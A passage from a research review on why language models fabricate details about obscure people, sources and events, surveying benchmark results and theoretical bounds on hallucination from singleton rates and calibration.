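The study therefore doesn't contradict Kandpal and colleagues, who counted documents containing both the subject and the answer. It shows that a model's familiarity with a subject does little to stop it from inventing an arbitrary detail about that subject. A model could answer most questions about a famous saint correctly and still invent the shelf mark of a manuscript of his Life. The models invented codes slightly more often for specific concepts than for general ones, with a correlation of 0.09, and the researchers suggest that this is because training text contains the general codes more often. The models almost stopped inventing codes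 when they could choose from five that a search program had retrieved.

### Choosing between two scientists

Frequency might also cause errors by drawing models towards famous names. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gave a description that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one out. One described a theoretical physicist who had given a prestigious lecture and belonged to the Royal Society, but had never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model had to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the correct answer was Witten.

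The researchers tested four models at two settings each, which mostly differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for one setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, while random guessing would give 50%. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have made them easier for it. The researchers scored each scientist's fame by combining page views, the length of the Wikipedia article and the number of its external links.

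In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what we would expect if fame attracted wrong answers. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. Error rates were also lower whenever either scientist was among the most famous 1%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models have no general preference for famous names, and that any bias toward a wrong name comes from more specific associations, such as between a person and a prize.

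This result counts against one way frequency might cause errors, but it fits the idea that models know more about people they have read about more often. To rule out Einstein, a model needs to know that he won the Nobel Prize, which is easier than knowing which prizes an obscure chemist won. The researchers asked about the two relevant facts separately, and the results support this explanation. When a model knew only one of the facts, it made more errors if it lacked the one that ruled out the wrong scientist. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning had an error rate of 46% in those cases and 32% when it lacked the other fact.

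Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist, it had already answered both separate questions correctly, so it could recall the facts but failed to apply them. When the prompt included profiles of both people, there were no errors in six of the eight settings.

The test provides little evidence about truly minor figures, because every scientist in it had a Wikipedia page and the method of choosing pairs favoured people with fuller records. The models also could not abstain, and the researchers say they did not test free invention about unknown subjects.

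### Recent models

Recent models can recall many more facts than those in the early studies, but they still often give wrong answers when they could abstain. In Artificial Analysis' current test, Claude Fable 5.1 declined or only partly answered about 10% of the questions and got more than twice as many wrong. These figures cover the whole test, so they don't show whether the model made more errors about the more obscure subjects.

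Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, came closer to testing obscure subjects by drawing entities at random from Wikidata. They tested 25 models, all from August 2025 or earlier. Each model had to write about 200 words on an entity, including three specified details, such as a person's birthplace and occupation, or decline if it had too little information about the entity. A program first compared the response with the entity's Wikipedia description. If the two were too different, the program marked the response as failing to describe the right entity. Otherwise, it checked the three details.

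| Model | Declined | Failed to describe the entity, out of responses given | The same, out of all questions | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 7% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 14% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 30% | 52% |

When GPT-5 mini answered, it was about as likely as GPT-5 to describe the entity wrongly. It produced about half as many wrong descriptions because it declined half the questions. The larger models usually identified the entity but still got many details wrong or left them out. The last column counts omissions as errors, so it overstates how much the models invented. The program's judgments of whether a response described the right entity matched human judgments only about 78% of the time.

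Robertson and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty from the popularity of the entity and the kinds of detail requested. Models tended to score lower on questions with higher estimated difficulty (rank correlation −0.40). This is limited evidence about rarity, because the estimate mixes popularity with other sources of difficulty, and the researchers set its weights using the models' results on other questions from the same test. The scores also gave partial credit for declining to answer.

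More capable models may be more cautious about names they have never seen. For *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qiu, Liu and colleagues wrote encyclopaedia-style descriptions of nonexistent entities and asked 14 models whether the text contained fabrications. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often answered that they were uncertain, while some smaller models were more willing to give a definite answer. Because every description was fabricated, the smaller models' readiness to say so gave them higher detection scores. The researchers think those scores may partly reflect overconfidence. It is also easier for a model to be cautious when judging a text than when writing one, because judging does not require it to supply any facts.

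*Beyond Questions* still has the most direct comparison for recent models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 differed much as Llama 2 and GPT-4 had three years earlier. For more obscure entities, a larger share of DeepSeek's claims were false, while GPT-5.4 mainly left more out.

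## What has been measured on historical people, religious texts and obscure sources?

Searches of research papers and news reports found no controlled measurement of how often language models fabricate about saints. In such a test, a model would answer the same questions about well-known and little-known saints, and graders would have to classify each claim as history, tradition or invention. For now, the evidence comes from related subjects: nineteenth-century philosophers, impossible meetings between famous people, past societies, and references to books and archives.

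Scripture would be a poor stand-in for saints' Lives. The Quran, for example, is a fixed text quoted all over the web, so a model has had many chances to learn it and a grader can check quotations word for word. Hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, are a closer match because they fill many collections, some better known than others, and Muslim scholars have long rejected some of the reports as forgeries. A grader would need to know those forgeries to avoid counting a repeated one as the model's own invention.

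### Philosophers born between 1800 and 1850

The closest test on people is Boudourides (2026), *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which took 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 from Wikidata. Most people on so long a list are minor figures, though that generation includes Nietzsche and William James. Boudourides sent the names in batches of 20 to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and asked for six details about each person. A program compared the answers with Wikidata for the 1,527 people it could match. When an answer didn't match Wikidata, the program looked it up in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

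| Detail | Answers given | In neither database |
|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 1,204 | 40.4% |
| Date of death | 1,076 | 73.1% |
| Date of birth | 1,085 | 73.3% |
| Birthplace | 1,134 | 80.3% |
| Field of work | 1,930 | 80.3% |
| Influences | 424 | 89.6% |

The birth dates are the most useful part of this, because a person has only one and there are few ways to write it. The model left the date blank for about 440 philosophers. Of the 1,085 dates it gave, about 280 matched Wikidata, ten more matched only DBpedia, and 795 matched neither. If every mismatch is an error, the model gave a false date for 52% of all the philosophers. When it didn't give the right date, it gave a false one instead of leaving a blank about 64% of the time.

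Some of those false dates were partly right. For Kuno Fischer, a German historian of philosophy, the model gave 22 April 1824, while Wikidata has 23 July 1824. The program accepted dates with the right year and month even if the day was wrong, but rejected those with only the right year, so it counted Fischer's as a mismatch. The model evidently had some information about when he was born and made up the rest. If the program had also required the right day, it would have accepted only about 18% of the birth dates given, down from 26%.

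The figure for influences is much weaker evidence of fabrication. Wikidata records only about 330 influences for all 1,527 people, so a well-informed historian's list would also fail to match most of the time. Wikidata lists none for Fischer, while the model named Kant and Hegel, and Fischer wrote at length about both. For Carl Stumpf, Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano, while the model named Franz Brentano, who was Stumpf's teacher. Boudourides calls such cases mismatches with a source and doesn't claim that they are all false.

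Birthplaces and countries fall in between. An answer may be counted as a mismatch if it gives "Breslau" where the entry has "Wrocław", or if it makes a Prussian a citizen of Germany. Even so, citizenship had by far the fewest mismatches, probably because a name often indicates the country, as it did in PopQA.

The first version of the study gave much higher figures, between 93.8% and 99.1%, but these were shares of the answers that had already failed to match Wikidata. They show only that DBpedia seldom confirmed an answer that Wikidata lacked. Quoting them as the share of all answers that the model invented overstates how often it fabricated.

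This is still the most direct evidence on minor historical people, and it shows poor accuracy on dates. But it comes from one small model that answered once, and asking about 20 people at a time may have made the answers less accurate. The scores also pool famous and obscure philosophers, so they cannot show whether the errors are concentrated among the obscure ones. Splitting the birth-date results by page views would be a simple way to check.

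### Meetings that could not have happened

Hagiographers liked to put their saints in the company of other saints, as the Life of Mewan does with Samson. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether models would similarly bring together people who could not have met. They made 1,500 pairs with non-overlapping lifetimes from a list of 400 well-known people, and asked 14 models to describe each pair's "famous meeting". One question paired Nietzsche with James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

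GPT-4 declined to answer almost every question. Alpaca 7B, an early open model, accepted the premise in 87% of cases, Falcon 40B in 78% and Mistral 7B in 68%. A model's size did not reliably predict whether it would decline. The smallest and largest Llama 2 models declined almost all the questions, while the middle 13-billion-parameter model answered 27% of them. Another model graded the responses and agreed with human readers on 83% of a sample, so small differences between the scores mean little.

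The researchers then looked for the origin of the invented meetings, using 100 examples from each of three models. Their scheme has three types of error, which for this task work as follows:

| Type | What the training text contained |
|---|---|
| A | Each person's name together with the dates of birth and death, so that the model could have worked out that they never met |
| B | A document that names both people, which might have suggested a connection |
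| C | No document that gives the name together with the dates, for at least one of the two |

Type B was rare for all three models. The test was generous, since two names can share a document that doesn't claim the two people met, yet it still found little that the models could have copied. Almost all the meetings were therefore fabrications in the sense used here, including the Type A cases, where the training text contained the information needed to reject the question. However, only OLMo's training text is public. For the Llama models, the researchers had to search a likely substitute, which may lack documents that were in the actual training text.

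A model that refuses these questions may still invent details about a single person. The same 14 models also wrote short biographies of people from the test by Min and colleagues. Llama 2 7B, which had refused almost all the questions about impossible meetings, wrote a biography 95% of the time, and 51% of the statements in those biographies had no support, compared with 13% for GPT-4. A meeting between Watt and Nietzsche is fairly easy to recognize as impossible because many sources show that they lived in different centuries, whereas a question about where an obscure abbot studied contains no such contradiction.

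The test also leaves out minor figures, because everyone on the list was noteworthy. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them had already nearly solved the task.

### Societies, regions and periods

Tests of historical knowledge more often concern societies than individuals. Researchers have been building the Seshat databank since 2011 to compare past societies. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, turned 36,000 of its entries, on some 600 societies, into multiple-choice questions. A typical question would be whether a certain kingdom had writing in a certain period. The answer choices were present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means that direct evidence is thin or missing and scholars have reasoned from something else. Few tests grade whether a model's answers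 reflect how good the evidence is, which is much of the problem with saints.

The researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately for each of the four answers and averaged the results, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing the most common answer. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure. In August 2024, the seven models tested scored between 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4o scored 63.2% when it only had to choose between present and absent, where guessing scores 50%. On both versions of the test, its score was about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect, so judging the quality of the evidence doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty.

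| Period or region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 40.7% |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| 500–1000 CE | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |

The models did worst on the most recent centuries, even though people have written most about them, so the amount of text alone does not explain accuracy. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models handle the limited knowledge of early periods well and the complexity of later ones less well. Questions about early periods may also be easier to answer by reasoning, since a model can infer that a particular Neolithic village had no court system without having read about it.

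The baseline score may also be higher for the earliest periods. Between 10,000 and 8000 BCE, two of the models score exactly 33.3%, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if only three of the four possible answers occurred in that period. The trend is therefore only weak evidence against the frequency effect, especially as nobody has counted the training documents relevant to each Seshat entry.

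Thin coverage would explain the low scores for Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, but not why Europe scores below Latin America, a gap too large to be chance for GPT-4 Turbo. The databank relies mostly on English-language sources. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of its 36,000 entries, and graduate assistants were responsible for the rest. The team expects review to change fewer than 5% of entries, so errors in the databank can't explain scores this low.

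The test cannot detect fabrication, because the model only picks one of four answers. It will sometimes pick the wrong one, but it has no opportunity to make up a king or a battle.

The format of a test can also make models look much better than they are. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fall sharply when the model could not have seen the questions in training, when the questions move from Western to world history, and when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions of MMLU, a widely used general test, but 46.0% on the Seshat questions, even though both offer four choices.

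Those two tests differ in difficulty, geography and how likely their questions are to have leaked into training text, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most. Within the Seshat questions, models do no better on Europe than on other regions. Hutchinson also concludes that historical reasoning is beyond frontier models, but he submitted the paper in November 2025 and the models have changed a good deal since. The point about format is less dated, and it applies directly here because people who ask about a saint want a written account and don't supply four possible answers.

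The Seshat team has since used models for that harder kind of task. Filling the databank by hand takes years and many research assistants, as Zsambok explains in *Persuasively Wrong* (2026), so the team had models gather data on assassinations, civil wars, rural uprisings and similar events in 571 societies, from the thirty-first century BCE to the present century. Reddish writes in *The Feverish Library* (2026) that the purpose was to identify phases of crisis in kingdoms, empires and states.

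People then had to check the models' output, and *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder, 2026) describes that work from a research assistant's point of view. A rural uprising in a small kingdom is a good parallel to an episode in a minor saint's life. Little may survive about either, people know roughly how such events go, and the model has to supply the event itself. However, these are researchers' accounts of a project with no comparison group, so they can't show whether models fabricated more about lesser-known societies.

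Other researchers want models to fill such gaps. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) tests whether models can supply missing events in historical timelines, within limits set by the surviving evidence. It reports that current models show some promise, but the results depend on how the prompt and the input are arranged, and the experiments covered one language and one cultural tradition. A historian can use an event known to be a reconstruction as a hypothesis, but a reader may take it for a recorded fact if it isn't labelled.

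### Old texts

Boudourides tested whether a model could reproduce the contents of an old book, much as someone interested in a saint might ask it to do. He asked gpt-4.1-mini to reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, which is free to read online. The 1911 entries contained 32% of the nouns the model listed and only 10% of the adverbs.

Most of the wrong words were on the right topic. Under "Dextrality", Roget listed words for the right-hand side, such as "starboard" and "dexter". The model produced "adroitness", "nimble" and "handy", which describe skill, a sense Roget did not give "Dextrality". The model recovered none of the 262 words in these entries that the 1911 edition marks as already obsolete, but recovered about 11% of the rest.

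Boudourides conjectures that present-day usage in the training text crowds out the older vocabulary, but he says his experiment can't confirm this. His prompt may also have contributed, because it limited each list to between 10 and 20 words, while the real entries average 92 words in all, and anyone shortening a list tends to keep the familiar words. The limit explains part of the low recall, but not why most of the words the model chose were not in the book.

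Giving the model the source helps a great deal, but a low average error can hide a serious failure. *Hallucination Check*, from the East Asian history blog Frog in a Well, covers 2,572 short news entries taken from 99 issues of the *Japan Magazine*. A similarity score flagged 54 of them as doubtful, and a manual review found that 25 were invented and two more had smaller errors, which is about 1% of all entries. But all 25 came from the issue for December 1923 and January 1924, and the blog links them to the transcription of that issue. An average issue has 26 entries, so it's quite possible that nearly everything recorded for those two months was invented, and spot checks of other issues would have missed it.

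### Invented references and archival records

Works on saints constantly cite manuscripts, editions and articles in local journals, and models invent these too. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for scholarly references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 supplied references in 48% of cases, and a third of its titles were missing from Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers. Llama 2 70B supplied them in 81% of cases, and 77% of its titles were missing. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary requests, because a false claim may have no genuine paper to support it. Some of the missing titles may also be real publications that the index lacks.

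Boudourides asked gpt-4.1-mini for the DOIs of 50 publications about COVID-19. DOIs are permanent identifiers, as arbitrary as the medical codes that Born and colleagues studied. The model left 38 blank and got the other 12 wrong. Eight of those led nowhere and four belonged to different publications. He also asked which later papers had cited each publication. The model named 53, and none was among the 638 on record. At least one of the papers it missed dates from 2025 or later and may not have been in the model's training data, but that doesn't explain the 53 it named.

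Archivists receive requests for documents that chatbots have invented. Historians of war and relief work make heavy use of the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples that sound right for the field but don't exist, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

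The ICRC notice overstates the problem when it says that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. GPT-4 turned down the impossible meetings, and even gpt-4.1-mini left most of the DOIs blank. Requests for imaginary records are also a poor basis for estimating how often models fabricate references, because archivists seldom hear from users whose references were correct, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked the models for references.

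Researchers can measure how often a model fabricates references by having it write about subjects of different obscurity and checking every reference. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports a test of this kind on GPT-4o in June 2025. The researchers chose three mental disorders that differ in how much research and public knowledge there is about them: major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote one general review and one on digital treatments, each in a fresh session. The researchers then searched databases and websites for each reference and classified it as fabricated, real but with mistakes, or fully accurate.

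With only one review for each combination, a single bad response could distort the comparison. The disorders may also differ in ways other than how well studied they are. Using many subjects and several responses for each would address both problems. A version for saints could ask for sources on Joan of Arc, Mewan and a Cornish saint honoured in a single parish.

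## Why are rare facts learned badly?

A model may be unable to state a fact about a minor saint because the fact never appeared in its training text, or appeared too rarely or in too few wordings for the model to recall it. Mathematical results give a lower limit on the errors that missing facts cause. Experiments on invented people show how much exposure to a fact a model needs before it can recall it.

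### Arbitrary facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A systematic fact follows from a rule. For example, anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared. An arbitrary fact doesn't follow from anything else in the training text, so a model can only learn it by reading it. The paper's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

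Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, and so are most saints' feast days. Austol's is an exception, because a model that had learned Mewan's feast day and the story of the deathbed promise could work out the date by adding seven days. For most saints there is no such clue, so the right date looks no more plausible than the other 364.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

We can estimate how common missing facts are from the facts that appear exactly once in a training text, even though we can't list the missing ones. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 minor saints each have one feast day and that the training text contains 1,500 statements about these dates.

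| How often the feast day appears | Saints | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 0 |
| Once | 300 | 300 |
| More than once | 300 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Here it is 300 / 1,500, or 20%. The denominator is the number of statements, not the number of saints. Any statement that a saint's feast day was unknown would have counted towards the 1,500 but not the 300.

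The singleton rate estimates how often the next statement from the same source would give a date that isn't in the model's training data. If we remove one of the 1,500 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the others gives the same saint's date, because 300 of the statements are singletons. A new statement is much like the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of giving a date that isn't in the training data. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

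More text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few things are very common and most are rare, the share that appears only once often stays constant as a collection grows. Copying lowers the rate, since a date that ten websites repeat is no longer a singleton, but developers try to remove duplicates before training. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala count meanings rather than sentences, so rewording a fact makes no difference. Measuring the rate for saints would therefore require recognising the same feast day in every language and phrasing.

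### From missing facts to false statements

A base model learns to imitate its training text. In the example, about a fifth of new statements from the source would concern saints whose dates aren't in that text, so a model that imitates the source well must also produce such statements about a fifth of the time. It can only guess the dates, so about 364 in every 365 of these statements will be false. A model that only repeated sentences from its training text would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the source poorly because it would never produce anything new.

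This argument depends on calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match how often things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. To measure calibration in a language model, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's total probability with how often its statements appear in the source.

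Their result holds with at least 99% probability over the training text:

*h* ≥ *M* − *Mis* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *h* is the share of the model's factual statements that are false, and *M* is the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document. *Mis* measures how miscalibrated the model is. *F* is the number of true statements of this kind, *H* is the number of plausible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents.

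The theorem assumes that every training document is accurate and contains at most one fact, and that after training, every statement the model hasn't read is equally likely to be true. Feast days violate the last assumption, because reading that a saint's feast is on 9 March rules out all other dates for that saint. Kalai and Vempala have versions with looser assumptions for such cases, but these give weaker guarantees. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of these versions becomes vacuous when the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out.

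Even without that difficulty, the 2023 result would be of little use for dates. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so 300*F*/*H* is about 0.82, and the bound is above zero only if *M* is more than 82%. The bound is much more informative for lunches or article titles, which have far more false possibilities for each true one.

### The 2025 bound

Kalai and colleagues proved a version that suits feast days better. It covers questions as well as unprompted statements, and allows the training text to say "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all the others. This is the formal meaning of "arbitrary" here. With at least 99% probability,

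*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *err* is the share of questions that the model answers falsely, *sr* is the singleton rate, and *N* is the number of training examples. *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, taking the smallest such number if questions differ. For dates it is 364, so 2/*E* is only about half a percentage point.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. For dates, it is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/364 and how often those same answers occur in the source. Pretraining should make *δ* small, because if it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor and rescaling would improve the model's predictions. Training keeps adjusting the weights until no simple improvements of this kind remain.

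The proof relates producing answers to classifying them as true or false. It uses a test in which half the items are true statements from the source and half are random false ones. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. If the model hasn't read about a saint and spreads its probability evenly over the year, each date gets 1/365 and fails. The test therefore wrongly rejects the true statements about these saints, which are a fifth of the true half, or 10% of all items. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers is at least about twice the error rate on this test, which gives 20%.

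With only 1,500 statements, the formula guarantees nothing, because the term containing *N* is about 2. If the proportions were the same in a collection of 150 million statements about arbitrary dates, that term would fall to 0.012, and the model would answer falsely at least (18.2% − *δ*) of the time. The Good-Turing estimate of 20% is still reasonable for the smaller collection, but without the 99% guarantee.

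Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala had described a simple model of this kind, which memorises everything in its training text and otherwise guesses at random, so it gets every singleton right. The singletons therefore serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, and the bound doesn't imply that models fail on facts they have read once.

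The 20% figure also depends on people asking about each saint in proportion to how often the source mentions that saint. If someone asked about all 1,000 saints once each, a model with a perfect memory that always gave a date would be wrong about roughly 399, or 40%. The questions people ask about obscure saints are closer to this even spread. If the model also failed to recall half of the singletons, its error rate would rise to about 55%.

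### Which details of a saint's life are arbitrary?

The bounds apply to some details of a saint's life much better than to others.

| Detail | How well the genre predicts it |
|---|---|
| Feast day, year of death, number of years as abbot | Hardly at all |
| Names of parents, teacher or birthplace | Poorly, though the saint's region narrows the choice |
| Martyr or not, monk or bishop | Fairly well, because there are few options |
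| Noble birth, pious childhood, healing miracles | Very well |

For a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a saint was a martyr, *E* is 1 and the term 2/*E* is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. With ten possible answers, the term still subtracts 22 percentage points from the singleton rate.

The argument is also weaker for facts that follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala mention "predictable eaters", people who have the same lunch in the same place every day. A model can learn such a habit and be right about a meal it never read about. Lives of saints follow similar patterns, since most monks in them fast and most founders find a spring. Kalai and Vempala allow a separate singleton rate for each type of fact, so a model could have a high minimum error rate for feast days and none for miracles.

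But a model can make fewer errors without fabricating less. The bounds count only false statements, so they leave out guesses that happen to be true, such as that an abbot healed the sick. They are therefore least informative about the stock episodes that a model can invent most easily.

The bounds also assume a single correct answer, but a model that has read about all three of Austol's recorded feasts has more than one supported answer. If the training text names movable feasts as well as dates, there are more than 365 possible answers.

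### Base models and abstention

Not every language model has to fabricate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error. The bound does not rule this out, because the program is badly calibrated as an imitation of ordinary text. In the example, a model that recalled the 600 feast days in its training data and abstained on the other 400 would also make no errors.

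Calibration is a natural result of pretraining, so the bounds mainly concern base models. A base model can learn to say "I don't know" from its training text, but only about as often as the phrase appears there. Kalai and Vempala observe that writers seldom begin to state a fact and then admit they don't know it. Someone who doesn't know a saint's feast day usually leaves it out.

Post-training can teach a model to abstain from answering by rewarding abstention, but it can also make the model less well calibrated. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Whether a finished assistant abstains depends on what its training rewards, and many common tests reward guessing.

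### Experiments on the singleton rate

Researchers can change how often facts appear in training text more easily for small models than for large ones. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, and measured how often models generated false statements.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 entries from a film database, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false entries rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The error rate was only about half the singleton rate, but this is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also increased.

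They then fine-tuned four larger models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies that each gave a name and six details, such as a birth date, college and employer. They kept the sample at 10,000 biographies but varied how often each one appeared, giving singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower singleton rates, the models learned faster, produced fewer false statements and answered more accurately.

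These results support the predicted link between singletons and errors, but they don't isolate it. With the sample size fixed, repeating some biographies meant including fewer different people. The models with low singleton rates therefore had fewer missing facts, but they also had less to memorise and more chances to memorise it. A bigram model can also produce a false entry by joining halves of two real ones, an error due more to its poor memory than to missing data.

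Miao and Kearns also tested calibration by deliberately making it worse. In one experiment, they trained a small T5 model on a dataset with a singleton rate of 27.65% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and the rate of false statements in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. This is consistent with the theory, in which more miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate.

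However, the same treatment made the GPT-2 models generate more false statements. These results are more relevant here because GPT-2 generates text in the same way as today's chatbots. Repeating examples at the beginning of training worked better for GPT-2, reducing false statements by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages had little effect on any model. A lower minimum doesn't guarantee fewer errors, and Miao and Kearns found no fixed formula linking the singleton rate, miscalibration and errors across models.

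The reduction would also do little for someone asking about a particular saint. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model already knows well, so it generates those more often when it can choose its own subject. It could then make fewer mistakes overall by writing more about St Martin, without knowing any more about Austol. When Miao and Kearns gave the T5 model a name and asked it to complete a detail, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began.

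### Facts a model has read but cannot recall

The bounds would still apply to a model that retained everything in its training data. Real models don't, partly because of the form in which facts appear in that data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with details such as birth date, birthplace, university and employer. They trained models on these biographies and then on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

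When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the questions correctly. Making the models larger or training them for longer didn't help. Accuracy rose greatly when each person had several differently worded biographies, or when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

Probes suggested why. When a model was trained on varied biographies, a probe could recover most of a person's details from the hidden states for the name alone. When it was trained on a single fixed biography, the information depended on the other words in the text, so the name in a question wasn't enough to retrieve it. Such a model can recite the right answer in its original context but may give a wrong one when asked directly.

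When the researchers mixed the questions and answers into the initial training instead of adding them afterwards, a model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half of the people, even with only one biography per person. Real training text contains plenty of questions and answers, so the near-zero result probably understates how well a commercial model would do.

Reading about famous people can also help a model learn about obscure ones. When some of the invented people, whom the researchers call celebrities, had many varied biographies, models correctly answered more questions about the others, who still had only one. A model that has read about Joan of Arc in hundreds of wordings may therefore learn more from its one page on a Cornish hermit. But the effect doesn't supply facts that are missing from the training data.

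### How many times does a model need to read a fact?

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store. They counted each appearance of a fact during training as an exposure, whatever the wording. Models stored about two bits of information per parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights) after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100.

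Models learn facts about minor saints badly because they see them too few times in training. These facts also compete for room with everything else in the training text, but they need very little of it. Choosing one of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so the feast days of 1,000 saints take about 8,500 bits, not counting the names. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits at the higher rate of two bits per parameter.

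Surrounding text makes this much worse for rare facts. The researchers mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text of no value. The table compares what the models then stored with what they stored after 100 exposures without the added text:

| Exposures to each useful fact, with the added text | Storage, compared with 100 exposures without it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower |
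| 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |

With the added text, the models learned almost nothing from 100 exposures, and even from 1,000 they learned less than they did from 100 without it. This could explain part of the frequency effect that Kandpal and colleagues measured, even for facts that a model has read many times. Putting a fixed marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold, because the models learned to prioritize marked text. A website's name could have a similar effect if it appeared on every page.

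Even the rarest facts in these experiments appeared 100 times, far more often than the feast day of a saint known in only one parish. Small models trained on invented people may also learn more slowly than large ones trained on real text. The experiments therefore don't show that a fact needs hundreds of exposures before a current model can learn anything from it.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real text. The researchers searched the training text of the OLMo 2 models for entities that appear exactly once, then asked the models four-option questions based on those passages. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 54% right and the largest, with 32 billion, got 68%, compared with 25% for guessing. For the most frequent entities, the scores were 87% and 92%.

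Models can therefore learn something from a single mention, and larger ones seem to learn more. But picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, and some questions may have been answerable by elimination. The same two models still scored about 33% and 44% on questions about events after their training ended, which they couldn't have read about. Some of the names counted as appearing only once may also have appeared more often, because the researchers searched only for exact names.

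### The general pattern comes first

Models also learn different kinds of information in a particular order. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) trained small models on invented biographies and tracked their predictions throughout training. To test knowledge about each person rather than memory of particular sentences, they used wordings that the model hadn't seen for that person.

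The models first learned which values each detail usually takes, such as the names of the universities and how common each one was. Their performance then stopped improving for a long time, at the level an ideal model would reach using these overall frequencies and no information about any individual. They began to connect particular people with particular details only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

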